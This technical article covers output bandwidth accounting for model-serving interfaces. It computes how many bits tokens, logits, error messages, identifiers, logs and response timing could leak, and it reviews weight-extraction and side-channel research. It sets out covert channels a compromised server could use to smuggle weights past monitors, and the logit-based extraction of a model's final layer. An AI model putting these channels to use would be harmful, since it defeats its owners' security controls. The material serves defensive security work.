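# Output bandwidth accounting for interfaces to protected model weights

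## What output bandwidth accounting counts

Output bandwidth accounting is a method for limiting the theft of an AI model through the service that runs it. The model's owner lists everything the service sends to its users, calculates the most bits each kind of output could carry, and keeps the total far below the size of the model. The arithmetic comes from communication theory. The method is useful because present-day models are far larger than the text they produce.

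A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Large language models have hundreds of billions of them, sometimes a trillion or more. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Anthropic gave the loss of safeguards as its reason for guarding weights when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Moving weights out of their protected environment without permission is usually called exfiltration. To let people use a model without giving them the weights, a company provides an interface, which is a service that accepts requests, runs the model and returns the results. Examples include a chatbot's website and the connection through which other companies' software calls a model.

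Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabularies from 32,000 tokens, in Llama 2, to 201,088, in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Before writing each token, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the standard formula that turns them into probabilities:

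pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. With T = 1, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Sampling then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. The model adds the token to the text and starts again.

The return channel is everything a requester can observe after a request. Many interfaces return only the sampled text. Some also return logits, or the logarithms of the top few probabilities (logprobs). Some let a customer train and download an adapter, a small set of extra matrices that modifies a model while the model's own weights stay fixed. The requester can also observe error messages, the length of an answer and the time it takes to arrive.

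### Capacity

The capacity of a return channel is the most bits it can carry per use. If a requester could receive any one of N distinguishable responses, then

capacity = log₂ N

An interface that can only answer yes or no has a capacity of 1 bit. One that returns one of sixteen error codes has a capacity of 4 bits. Only distinguishable responses count toward N, so rounding numbers before sending them lowers N by merging many responses into one.

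The measure goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon preferred the logarithm to the raw count partly because it matches the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much as one. Capacities add over repeated requests for the same reason. If each request can produce N possible responses, two requests can produce N × N pairs of responses, and log₂(N × N) = 2 log₂ N. After k requests the total is k log₂ N. The total is no higher if the requester chooses each request after studying the earlier answers, because there are still at most Nᵏ possible sequences of answers. Capacities also add across machines, so a site with 10,000 servers can output 10,000 times the limit set for each server.

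The number of possible responses limits what an attacker can steal. If the weights fill M bits, 2^M different files are possible. An attacker who has received only C bits can have seen at most 2^C different sequences of responses, and so can produce at most 2^C different guesses. If C is smaller than M, the attacker cannot produce most of the possible files. Rinberg and colleagues build their formal bounds on this kind of count. They replace the weights with a random string of n bits and ask how likely an attacker is to rebuild it from a message that the defender's checks let through. If the checks accept no more than 2^C messages, the chance of success is at most 2^C / 2^n. An attacker who is 20 bits short therefore succeeds at most about once in a million attempts. Real weights are not random strings, and an attacker can compress them to move fewer bits, so M should be the size of the smallest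 copy worth stealing.

Capacity is a maximum, and actual traffic can fall well below it. In Shannon's example of a teletype line, each of the 32 symbols represents 5 bits, so a line that sends n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits a second, even when the source produces information at a much lower rate.

### An outside user and a compromised server

How far actual leakage falls below capacity depends on who the attacker is. An outside user can only send requests to an interface that works as designed, so they learn only what the model's genuine outputs reveal about the weights. An attacker who controls a compromised server holding the weights can put any data into its responses, including the weights themselves, piece by piece.

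For the outside user the gap is usually huge. Take a fixed request, write W for the weights and Y for the response, and split the uncertainty in the response into two parts:

H(Y) = I(W; Y) + H(Y | W)

H(Y) is the average surprise of the response in bits, which can never exceed the capacity. I(W; Y) is the part that gives the user information about the weights. H(Y | W) is the part that comes from random sampling, which would surprise even someone who had the weights. It makes up much of the surprise in ordinary text. When the answer is predictable, such as the capital of France, both parts are very small.

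Suppose a user sends the same request a million times and counts how often the first token of the answer is a particular token whose probability is near one half. The user can then estimate that probability to within about a tenth of a percentage point, which amounts to roughly 10 bits of information. The capacity of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 is about 17.6 million bits. The user could learn more by counting the other tokens as well, but nothing close to the capacity.

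Logits reveal much more per request than samples do because they involve no random draw. Even so, an honest model's logit vectors have a rank structure that makes them partly redundant. What people have recovered through interfaces alone is correspondingly modest. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites the recovery of the exact weights of a logistic classifier, a very simple model, and the exact final layer of a much larger one.

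Outside users can also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Brown and colleagues exclude it from their threat model. An output budget based on the size of the weights gives no assurance against distillation, because an imitation may be useful long before its maker has collected as many bits as the weights contain.

A compromised server has none of the outside user's limitations. It can fill the 16 bits that normally hold a logit with 16 bits of the weight file, and it can choose tokens that encode the weights instead of sampling tokens at random. Encoding the weights in arbitrary tokens would produce gibberish, which a simple filter could catch, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to choose among plausible words and send fewer bits per token. That restriction is only as strong as the inspection, and without inspection the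 attacker can use the full capacity of the output.

Rinberg and colleagues assume that an external party controls the requests, the sampling settings and the rate of queries, and that an internal party can also rewrite every outgoing message. They assume that no information escapes through timing or other side channels, but an owner who wants a complete account has to count those paths or close them.

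Capacity bounds both attackers because it depends only on the set of possible responses, not on how one is chosen. Neither a clever encoding nor a bug in the model's software can get around the bound, provided that the limit on responses is enforced somewhere the attacker does not control. However, capacity accounting treats every output as if a thief had written it, so an owner who uses it may refuse a researcher a set of logit vectors that would have revealed very little in honest operation. Whether that is overcautious depends on how likely the owner thinks a compromised server is. Rinberg and colleagues expect true leakage to be much lower than their worst-case figures, but they use those figures because they consider any guess about what a "reasonable" attacker would do brittle.

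### Days to exfiltrate

Dividing the size of the weights by the attacker's daily allowance gives a time:

days to exfiltrate = size of the weights in bits / bits the attacker can use per day

Brown and colleagues use a more detailed version of the formula, T = (M × c) / (E × N × s). M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of user accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of the output bits that can hold hidden data. With no compression, c = 1, and the formula reduces to the basic one.

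A model with 1 trillion parameters (another word for weights), each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. A token from a vocabulary of about 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits, so about 4.5 × 10¹¹ tokens could carry the whole model. If the service returned 10 billion tokens a day and the attacker could use all of them at full capacity, the theft would take 45 days. If the attacker could use only a hundredth of that capacity, it would take more than 12 years.

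Suppose a model of the same size has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and its interface returns full logit vectors, with one logit per token. At 16 bits per logit, each vector carries 1.6 million bits, as much as about 96,000 tokens sampled from that vocabulary. Five million such vectors could carry the model's weights, and a busy service could send that many in a day. Returning full logit vectors can therefore affect the budget far more than any plausible growth in the number of users.

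The size of the weights also depends on their storage format. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model, whose weights are public. At 16 bits each, the parameters would fill about 1.9 × 10¹² bits. OpenAI quantized most of them, reducing each to 4.25 bits, and the published file takes up 60.8 GiB, or about 5.2 × 10¹¹ bits. About 30 billion tokens, or three days' output from the imaginary service above, could carry that file.

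Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that take days or weeks and give a security team time to step in, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. Brown and colleagues calculate that if the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With p at 1 percent, a 45-day theft succeeds about 64 percent of the time, and a 450-day theft about 1 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed p is a simplification, and it probably overstates a fast thief's chances, because faster theft is easier to notice.

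### Why weights, and not passwords or source code

Output bandwidth accounting depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the facility. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable state attackers, proposes hardware limits on the data leaving the part of a network where systems can read the weights directly. It adds that an owner needs other controls if the models are not substantially larger than the necessary outputs.

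Growth in model size helps the defender. In the OPT family, according to *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models*, parameter counts run from 125 million to 175 billion while the vocabulary stays at 50,272. A token therefore has the same capacity in the largest model as in the smallest, and stealing the largest at equal precision takes 1,400 times as many tokens. A larger vocabulary helps the thief only slightly, since going from 32,000 tokens to 201,088 raises the capacity of each token from 15.0 bits to 17.6. Popularity helps the thief more, because users of a successful service expect to make an enormous number of requests. The risk is therefore greatest for a small model with heavy traffic.

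Limiting output can't protect small secrets, because the ratio is unfavorable from the start. The table uses the same two capacities as before: 17.6 bits for a token from a vocabulary of 200,000 and 1.6 million bits for a vector of 100,000 logits.

| What leaves | Size in bits | Tokens needed | Logit vectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit cryptographic key | 256 | 15 | 1 |
| One kilobyte of research notes | 8,000 | 455 | 1 |
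| One megabyte of source code | 8 × 10⁶ | about 450,000 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b as published | 5.2 × 10¹¹ | about 3 × 10¹⁰ | about 330,000 |
| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 8 × 10¹² | about 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 5 million |

No usable service could cap output at fewer than fifteen tokens. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) compares stealing a kilobyte of a company's best research secrets each month with stealing two terabytes of weights. He puts the difference in bandwidth at about a million times, but his figures imply two billion. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that the ideas behind AI models lack a natural "size defense". Some of the most valuable ideas are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call, which does not pass through the interface.

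Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole, but a single page of research notes can be valuable on its own.

Close inspection of the outputs does not protect small secrets either. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a monitor that re-runs a server's responses on a trusted machine. Some simulated attacks that hid about 0.03 bits in each token went undetected throughout the 250-response test. At that rate, leaking the trillion-parameter model would take 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens, while leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,500, or a few long answers.

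## Covert-channel limits, error messages and timing, from 1973

Computer security researchers were measuring leaks through permitted outputs decades before large models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. It may do its job correctly and still pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

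Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as the program writing a file that its owner can read later. The bill for the program's work is a less obvious one. The owner has to receive a copy, and the program can choose the amount so that its digits encode the customer's data. Lampson estimated that a restricted form of bill would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much more. The program can also vary how hard it works the machine, so that another program running at the same time notices the difference in speed. Other activity on the machine makes this signal noisy, but Lampson pointed out that codes from information theory can get a message through reliably however faint the signal is, provided it is not zero. He called paths like this last one, which nobody designed to carry information, covert channels.

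A model interface has a similar structure, except that the secret belongs to the provider rather than the customer. A compromised server corresponds to the untrusted program, the requester to the program's owner, and the token count on an invoice to the bill.

Lampson's strict remedy was to let the customer control everything sent through these channels. The customer would fix the bill in advance, as with a purchase order, and the operating system would hold the program to an agreed load by slowing it down or generating pointless disk traffic. He conceded that this could be inefficient and suggested bounding the capacity of the covert channels instead for customers who could accept some leakage. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner similarly concluded in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) that designers could close storage paths with little loss of efficiency,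 but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

### The thresholds of 1985

If some leakage has to remain, someone has to decide how much. The Department of Defense (1985) did so in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the American standard for computers that handle classified information. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, separates storage channels, in which one program writes something that another can read, from timing channels, in which one program changes the response times that another observes. It then gives three figures:

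- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's bandwidth counts as high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and the department thought it wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave as fast as a common device normally produced output.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Many slow channels were so deeply embedded in system designs that removing them would have cost too much.
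- Above 1 bit in 10 seconds, the system should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible.

A channel of 1 bit per second can carry about 10.8 kilobytes a day, and one at the audit threshold about 1 kilobyte. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a handbook for the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) noted that no specific policy justified the two lower figures. He argued that the right limit depends on the secret, and gave two examples.

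Gligor's first example is a computer that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images, each about 2.1 million bits, and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. A thief needs about 200 seconds to steal an image, so in an hour they get 18 images, less than 0.2 percent of the collection. Gligor considered that threat negligible, partly because an audit would probably detect such a long theft. The second example is a computer that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, which is five million times lower than the rate in the first example. Model weights resemble the satellite images, and the keys that protect the weights resemble the encryption keys.

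Gligor also explained how to calculate a channel's bandwidth. If N(t) is the number of different transmissions that can take place in time t, then

C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t, as t grows without limit

A covert channel's bandwidth is the capacity of a single response divided by the time it takes. In Secure Xenix, a hardened version of the Unix operating system, one program could send a bit to another by filling a shared table of files or leaving room in it. The second program read the bit by trying to open a file and seeing whether the attempt failed. Each bit took about 21 milliseconds on average, which gives roughly 47 bits per second. Gligor told analysts to assume no noise, no other programs on the machine and no time lost in coordination. Other programs can cut a channel's bandwidth by as much as 75 percent, but nobody can guarantee that they will be running during a theft.

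Several of his channels used error messages. Unix returns an error if a program tries to delete a directory that still contains files. A program with access to secrets can therefore send a bit by adding a file to a directory or removing it, and a program without that access can read the bit by trying to delete the directory. An error means 1 and success means 0. This channel has no noise because no other user can interfere.

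For channels that signal by using up a shared resource, one of Gligor's remedies was to delay the error response. Such errors are rare in ordinary use, so the delay barely affects honest users, while a thief who depends on errors has to wait for every one. He was more cautious about auditing, because a thief can encrypt the data before sending it to hide what left, and auditors often cannot distinguish a covert transmission from innocent activity. He also noted that the 1985 Criteria did not require anyone to add up the bandwidths of separate channels, and he advised doing so when channels run in parallel.

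### Quantitative information flow

A rate in bits per second does not measure how dangerous each bit is. Researchers in quantitative information flow try to measure what a program's output reveals about a secret input. Until 2009 most used Shannon's mutual information, I(W; Y), the average number of bits that the output Y reveals about the secret W.

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, showed that this average can be misleading. Suppose the secret is a random 64-bit number. Program A outputs the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise outputs 1. Program B always outputs the last nine bits. By Shannon's measure, A leaks about 8.2 bits and B leaks 9. But A reveals the complete secret one time in eight, while an attacker who sees B's output still has to guess the other 55 bits.

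Smith proposed measuring the chance that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Before seeing any output, the best guess is the most probable secret, which gives a probability of success V(W). After seeing the output, the attacker picks the most probable secret that remains:

V(W) = max over w of P(W = w)

V(W | Y) = Σ over y of P(Y = y) × max over w of P(W = w | Y = y)

min-entropy leakage = log₂ [V(W | Y) / V(W)]

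By this measure B still leaks 9 bits, but A leaks about 61.

The capacity bound follows from the same kind of count that limits an attacker's guesses at the weights. Take a deterministic program, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same secret, with N possible outputs. The attacker has one best guess for each output, and no secret had a starting probability above V(W). The chance of success is therefore at most N × V(W), so

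min-entropy leakage ≤ log₂ N

Smith proved that the leakage is exactly log₂ N when all secrets are equally likely. The upper bound also holds for programs that make random choices, because randomness in the output can only make the attacker's guess worse. For deterministic programs, Smith found that log₂ N is also the Shannon capacity, the largest average leak under any distribution of secrets. An owner who counts distinguishable responses therefore does not have to choose between the two measures, which differ only for leaks below the maximum.

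The bound becomes looser when a requester asks many questions. Smith compared a password checker, which reports whether a guess is right, with a program that reports whether a guess is too high. Both answer yes or no, so each can leak at most 1 bit per question. Twenty password guesses can separate the possible secrets into only 21 groups, while twenty well-chosen comparisons can separate them into about a million. Both programs stay within the bound of 20 bits, but only the comparison program comes close to it. Budgeting 1 bit for every yes-or-no answer is therefore safe in both cases, but it greatly overestimates how much the password checker leaks.

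### Error messages, counts and logs

The log₂ N bound is most useful for the small fields that surround a model's answer, because designers can often reduce N there with little harm to users. An interface with twenty fixed error codes returns at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, per failed request. If it instead returns 4 KB of free-form error text, the capacity is 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 bits, more than 7,000 times as much. Restricting the text to the 95 printable ASCII characters lowers this only to about 27,000 bits.

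Detailed error messages help developers find bugs. A service that restricts them can keep some of that benefit by logging the full text internally and sending the requester a code that points to a page of documentation. A separate machine between the model server and the requester, called a gateway, has to hold the list of permitted codes and replace anything else with a generic failure, because a compromised server could bypass the list.

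Twenty extra error codes barely increase N, the number of possible responses, when a request could already return a long answer. They still matter because the accounting often omits failed requests. If a quota counts only the tokens in successful answers, a requester can cause any number of failures without using it up.

The same arithmetic applies to the other fields. The table compares a loose and a restricted version of each, assuming the worst case, in which the server is compromised.

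| Return channel | Loose form | Bits | Restricted form | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 4 KB of free text | 32,768 | one of 20 codes | 4.3 |
| Status field | 32 bytes of free text | 256 | one of 4 values | 2.0 |
| Request identifier | 128 bits set by the server | 128 | set by the gateway | 0 |
| Count of hidden tokens | exact, below 100,000 | 16.6 | rounded down to a thousand | 6.6 |
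| Response time | to the millisecond, up to 60 seconds | 15.9 | one of 7 release times | 2.8 |
| Log returned to the user | 200 lines of 100 bytes | 160,000 | 200 lines from 50 fixed templates | 1,129 |

A compromised server can leak weights through request identifiers if it chooses them. Gligor described a channel in which a program could detect from consecutive process numbers whether another program had started a process, and he recommended assigning the numbers at random. Random assignment defeats an observer who watches a counter, but not a compromised server that chooses the numbers, because 128 bits of encrypted weights look exactly like a random identifier. Having the gateway assign the identifier removes the channel.

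The length of an answer is easy to count twice. A requester who can read the answer can see how long it is, and the capacity of the text already includes every permitted length. A separate token count adds nothing if the gateway calculates it from the visible text, but it does add capacity if the model server reports it or if it covers tokens the requester never sees, as when a service charges for hidden reasoning. Rounding the count reduces that capacity but makes bills less exact. A monthly total is a better compromise, since an exact number below a trillion carries at most 40 bits and the customer receives only one a month.

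Logs are the largest item in the table even after restriction, because every line adds bits. If each of the 200 templated lines also includes an unrestricted 32-bit number, the log's capacity rises by 6,400 bits, several times what the templates carry. To reduce this, an owner can round the numbers, return fewer lines, or send the user only a summary computed at the gateway.

### Timing

A filter that inspects the fields of a response cannot detect information encoded in its timing. If a requester can measure response time to the nearest millisecond and the service allows up to 60 seconds, there are 60,000 possible times, or 15.9 bits per response. Network delays make the measurement less precise, but as with Lampson's noisy channel, a sender can compensate by repeating the signal or using an error-correcting code.

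The strictest remedy is to release every answer after the same delay. Only one response time is then possible, so timing carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits, but everyone has to wait as long as the slowest permitted answer. A less strict remedy is to use time buckets, where the gateway holds each answer until the next permitted release time. With m release times, the channel carries at most log₂ m bits per response. With releases at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 60 seconds, the bound is 2.8 bits, but an answer that is ready after 17 seconds has to wait until 32. With a release every second, the bound rises only to 5.9 bits, and no answer is held for more than a second. Halving the width of the buckets adds one bit per response, so an owner can often use fairly narrow ones.

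*An Evaluation of Bucketing* tested two implementations and found that outputs left within a short interval after each bucket boundary. An observer could therefore distinguish many more times than there were buckets, which raised the theoretical bound. The measured capacity still fell by 84 percent when the buckets ran inside the application and by 78 percent when they ran in the operating system's kernel. Because real machines add these small delays, an owner who writes log₂ m in a budget has to show that the delays do not depend on anything the server controls.

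Streaming makes timing much harder to bound. Chat services usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and each gap between pieces is a separate signal. An answer with 1,000 gaps, each recognizably short or long, has 2^1000 possible timing patterns and can therefore carry 1,000 bits. *Mirage* (2026), which describes a defense against attackers who use response times to learn what a service has stored from earlier prompts, explains why delaying only the first piece does not solve the problem. The model keeps writing while the service holds the first piece, so the next several pieces wait behind it. They then leave in a burst with unusually small gaps, and the requester can tell that the first piece was delayed.

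*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a more general remedy, which wraps the whole service in a mitigator that delays outputs so that their timing carries only a bounded amount of information. The mitigator can be built without knowing how the service works. It can meet any chosen bound, but a tighter bound makes the service slower.

In a simple version for streamed answers, the gateway could release one token every 50 milliseconds. If the next token is not ready in time, the gateway doubles the interval for the rest of the answer, and at the fifth late token it ends the answer. Timing then reveals only which release times the server missed. With 1,000 tokens and at most five misses, there are about 8 × 10¹² possibilities, so the bound is about 43 bits instead of 1,000. An attacker who uses that capacity also makes answers visibly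 slow or incomplete, which the operator can investigate.

### What streamed answers reveal in practice

Recent attacks on chat services confirm that timing and packet sizes carry usable information over ordinary networks. Encryption does little to prevent this, because common protocols scramble a message's content but leave its length and timing almost unchanged (*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, 2026).

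McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much an eavesdropper could learn from encrypted answers. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the size and arrival time of each packet. They trained classifiers on these records to pick out the money-laundering questions. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98 percent on a standard measure that combines precision with the share of targets found. Packet sizes were more informative than timing, and one type of classifier averaged 97.1 percent with sizes alone and 71.8 percent with timing alone.

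*NetEcho* (2025) goes further, using packet lengths and intervals to help infer the content of conversations. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the number of output tokens from the total response time. Even that single number revealed details such as the target language of a translation.

All of this work recovered facts about prompts and conversations, not about weights, and the servers were uncompromised and leaked by accident. A compromised server could deliberately vary the same sizes and delays, and the experiments show that an observer could detect the variations. An accomplice watching the network could receive signals hidden in other customers' traffic, so per-account limits would not cover this channel.

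The defenses that McDonald and Bar Or tested lowered the score only modestly on the model they chose as resistant to mitigation. Random padding reduced it from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, grouping tokens in fives from 98.2 to 94.8, and inserting fake packets from 98.1 to 93.3. Fake packets also typically doubled or tripled traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random-length padding to their streamed answers, and McDonald and Bar Or judged that this probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques.

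Random padding adds noise to packet sizes, but a compromised server can still influence those sizes and get a message through by repeating it. Padding every packet to the same size removes that influence, so packet sizes can't carry any bits. This wastes a modest amount of bandwidth for text, because tokens are only a few bytes long.

### Small channels and large models

A few bits per request hardly matter when the fields are well restricted and the model is full-sized. The restricted fields in the table, excluding the log, add up to 15.8 bits per request. At a million requests a day, they would take about 1,400 years to carry the trillion-parameter model's 8 × 10¹² bits (one terabyte) of weights.

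The loose versions carry much more, about 193,000 bits per request in total, and at the same traffic they could move the whole model in 41 days. The free-form error text alone would need 244 days. The templated log falls between the tight and loose versions, at about 19 years. An owner who assumes these fields are small without counting their bits could miss a channel larger than the answer text, since a 1,000-token answer carries at most about 17,600 bits.

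Small channels can also leak secrets that are smaller than the main model's weights. At 15.8 bits per request, a 256-bit key takes 17 requests. An architectural detail such as the number of layers can take just one, because a number from 1 to 256 fits in 8 bits. An adapter with four million parameters at 16 bits each is 64 million bits, which the restricted fields could leak in about four days at a million requests a day. Limits that are adequate for the main model can therefore be far too generous for an adapter trained on a customer's private data.

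The 1985 thresholds also offer less protection at the scale of a data center. A single channel of 100 bits per second would take about 2,500 years to carry the trillion-parameter model, but ten thousand servers with one such channel each would take 93 days. At 1 bit per second each, they would take about 25 years. Gligor's advice to sum parallel channels therefore matters more for a model provider than it did for the owner of one shared computer.

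That sum needs a separate entry for timing. Delaying a packet adds no bytes to it, so a hardware cap on the data leaving a host does not limit what the delay can signal. Rinberg and colleagues assume no side channels, so their checks on a model's text do not cover timing either.

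## Prediction interfaces and what logits reveal, from 2016

The worst-case figures for error text, logs and timing apply when an attacker controls the server. Otherwise, a requester learns only what the model's real outputs reveal about its weights. Researchers have been measuring this since 2016, when commercial prediction services were new and a few hundred queries were enough to copy a small model completely. Outsiders have so far recovered only the last layer of large commercial language models, although they can also train other models to imitate the answers.

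### Copying small models

In 2016 Amazon, BigML and several other companies let customers upload data, trained models on it, and answered queries to those models. Most of them returned a confidence value along with the predicted class. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that these values were enough to copy many of the models. In logistic regression, a common method for sorting cases into two classes, the confidence p is

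p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

Here x is a list of d numbers describing the case, w holds the model's d weights, and β is one further constant. The user chooses x and sees p. Rearranging the formula gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

which is a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns. After d + 1 random queries, the user almost always has enough equations to solve for all of them.

Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts and then attacked them from outside. On Amazon's service, they copied a 650-parameter digit-recognition model with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. They used a different method and 1,150 queries to copy a decision tree on BigML.

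An honest server leaks the weights of models this small almost as fast as a compromised one could. Amazon returned confidence scores to 16 significant digits, or about 53 bits, and each answer from a two-class model determines roughly one parameter.

Rounding the confidences to four or five decimal places did not affect the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than attacks that used class labels alone. Extraction was still possible with the confidences removed, but it took up to 100 times as many queries. Copying small neural networks from labels alone, for example, took 100 queries per parameter, or 108,200 per model on average, before the copies agreed with the originals on 98 to 99 percent of inputs. At that rate a trillion-parameter model would take 10¹⁴ queries, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the method would still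 work at that size.

### The last layer of a language model

Equation solving does not carry over to a whole language model. The inputs are tokens, which a user cannot adjust by tiny amounts, and most layers transform the data in ways that linear equations can't describe. The last step is an exception. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used it to recover part of several models that OpenAI was selling at the time. In that step the model computes

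z = W g(x)

The earlier layers turn the prompt x into the hidden state g(x), a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The weight matrix W has h columns and one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by g(x) gives the vector z of l logits. The width h is much smaller than the vocabulary size l. In Meta's LLaMA models, for instance, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192.

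In a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, where the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third logit is always the sum of the first two. A hidden state of (3, 1) gives the logits (3, 1, 4), and a hidden state of (0, 2) gives (0, 2, 2). Every logit vector this model can produce therefore lies on the same plane in three-dimensional space. Two logit vectors that are not multiples of each other determine that plane, so a third gives no more information about it.

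The same reasoning applies at full size. If a user collects the logits from n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q, and H is the matrix of the corresponding hidden states, then

Q = W H

Because W has only h columns, the rank of Q (the number of linearly independent columns) cannot exceed h. The rank normally rises by one with each new prompt until it reaches h, then stops, so slightly more than h logit vectors are enough to reveal the width.

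Rounding errors blur this limit, so Carlini and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent directions and gives the strength of each, called its singular value. These values fall sharply after the last real direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the sharpest fall came at 2,047. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768 and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

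The decomposition also yields the layer, up to an unknown h-by-h matrix. It has the form

Q = U Σ Vᵀ, with U Σ = W G

where G is the unknown matrix. The user knows the plane on which the logits lie but not the axes that the model uses inside it. In the toy model, halving every weight in W and doubling every hidden state would leave all the logits unchanged, so no quantity of logits could distinguish the two versions. Carlini and colleagues proved that logits alone cannot determine W exactly in a transformer with residual connections, the standard design for language models. After they corrected for G, the typical error in the recovered weights of the open models was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix.

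Users can narrow G down further. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, so the hidden states lie on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that fitting this ellipsoid determines G up to an unknown rotation, which leaves about h²/2 free numbers instead of h². Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the fit on a very small model but thought it would take too many resources for large ones.

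OpenAI's interface returned logprobs for only the top few tokens, but it also accepted a logit bias, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could recover the missing logits by using the two together. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the final layers of ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048) for about $4 and $12. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They did not extract that model's final layer, but they estimated that the queries would cost under $2,000 for one version and up to $8,000 for another.

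Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same low-rank structure. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Since designers usually choose powers of two, they guessed that the model's true width was 4,096 and that a few hundred corrupted outputs had raised the estimate. They considered the leak more useful than harmful. The subspace is a signature of the model, so customers can use it to check whether a provider has changed the model without telling them.

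### How much of the model the logits reveal

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 has 100,000 × 4,096, or about 410 million, parameters in its last layer. If the whole model has 1 trillion parameters, the layer makes up 0.04 percent of it. The user learns slightly less than the full layer, because the unknown matrix G accounts for 4,096², or about 17 million, of its parameters. The last layer is a larger share of smaller models, at about 1.9 percent of LLaMA 7B and 0.4 percent of LLaMA 65B.

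The attack obtains only this layer, however many vectors the interface returns. At 16 bits per logit, each vector can carry 1.6 million bits, so the first 4,096 vectors can carry 6.6 × 10⁹ bits, exactly the size of the layer at 16 bits per parameter. Capacity accounting counts another 1.6 million bits for every later vector, although the user already has everything about W that logits can reveal. Five million vectors are enough for a compromised server to send the whole model, but an outside user who collected that many from an honest server would still have only one layer from this attack.

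An owner who trusts the server can calculate a tighter bound. Once the output matrix W is fixed, the hidden state determines every logit. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values, so each logit vector carries at most 65,536 bits, about one twenty-fourth of its raw capacity. This bound fails if the server is compromised, because the server can then fill the vector with any values. In principle, the owner could restore the bound by keeping W on a separate trusted machine that receives only the hidden state and calculates the logits.

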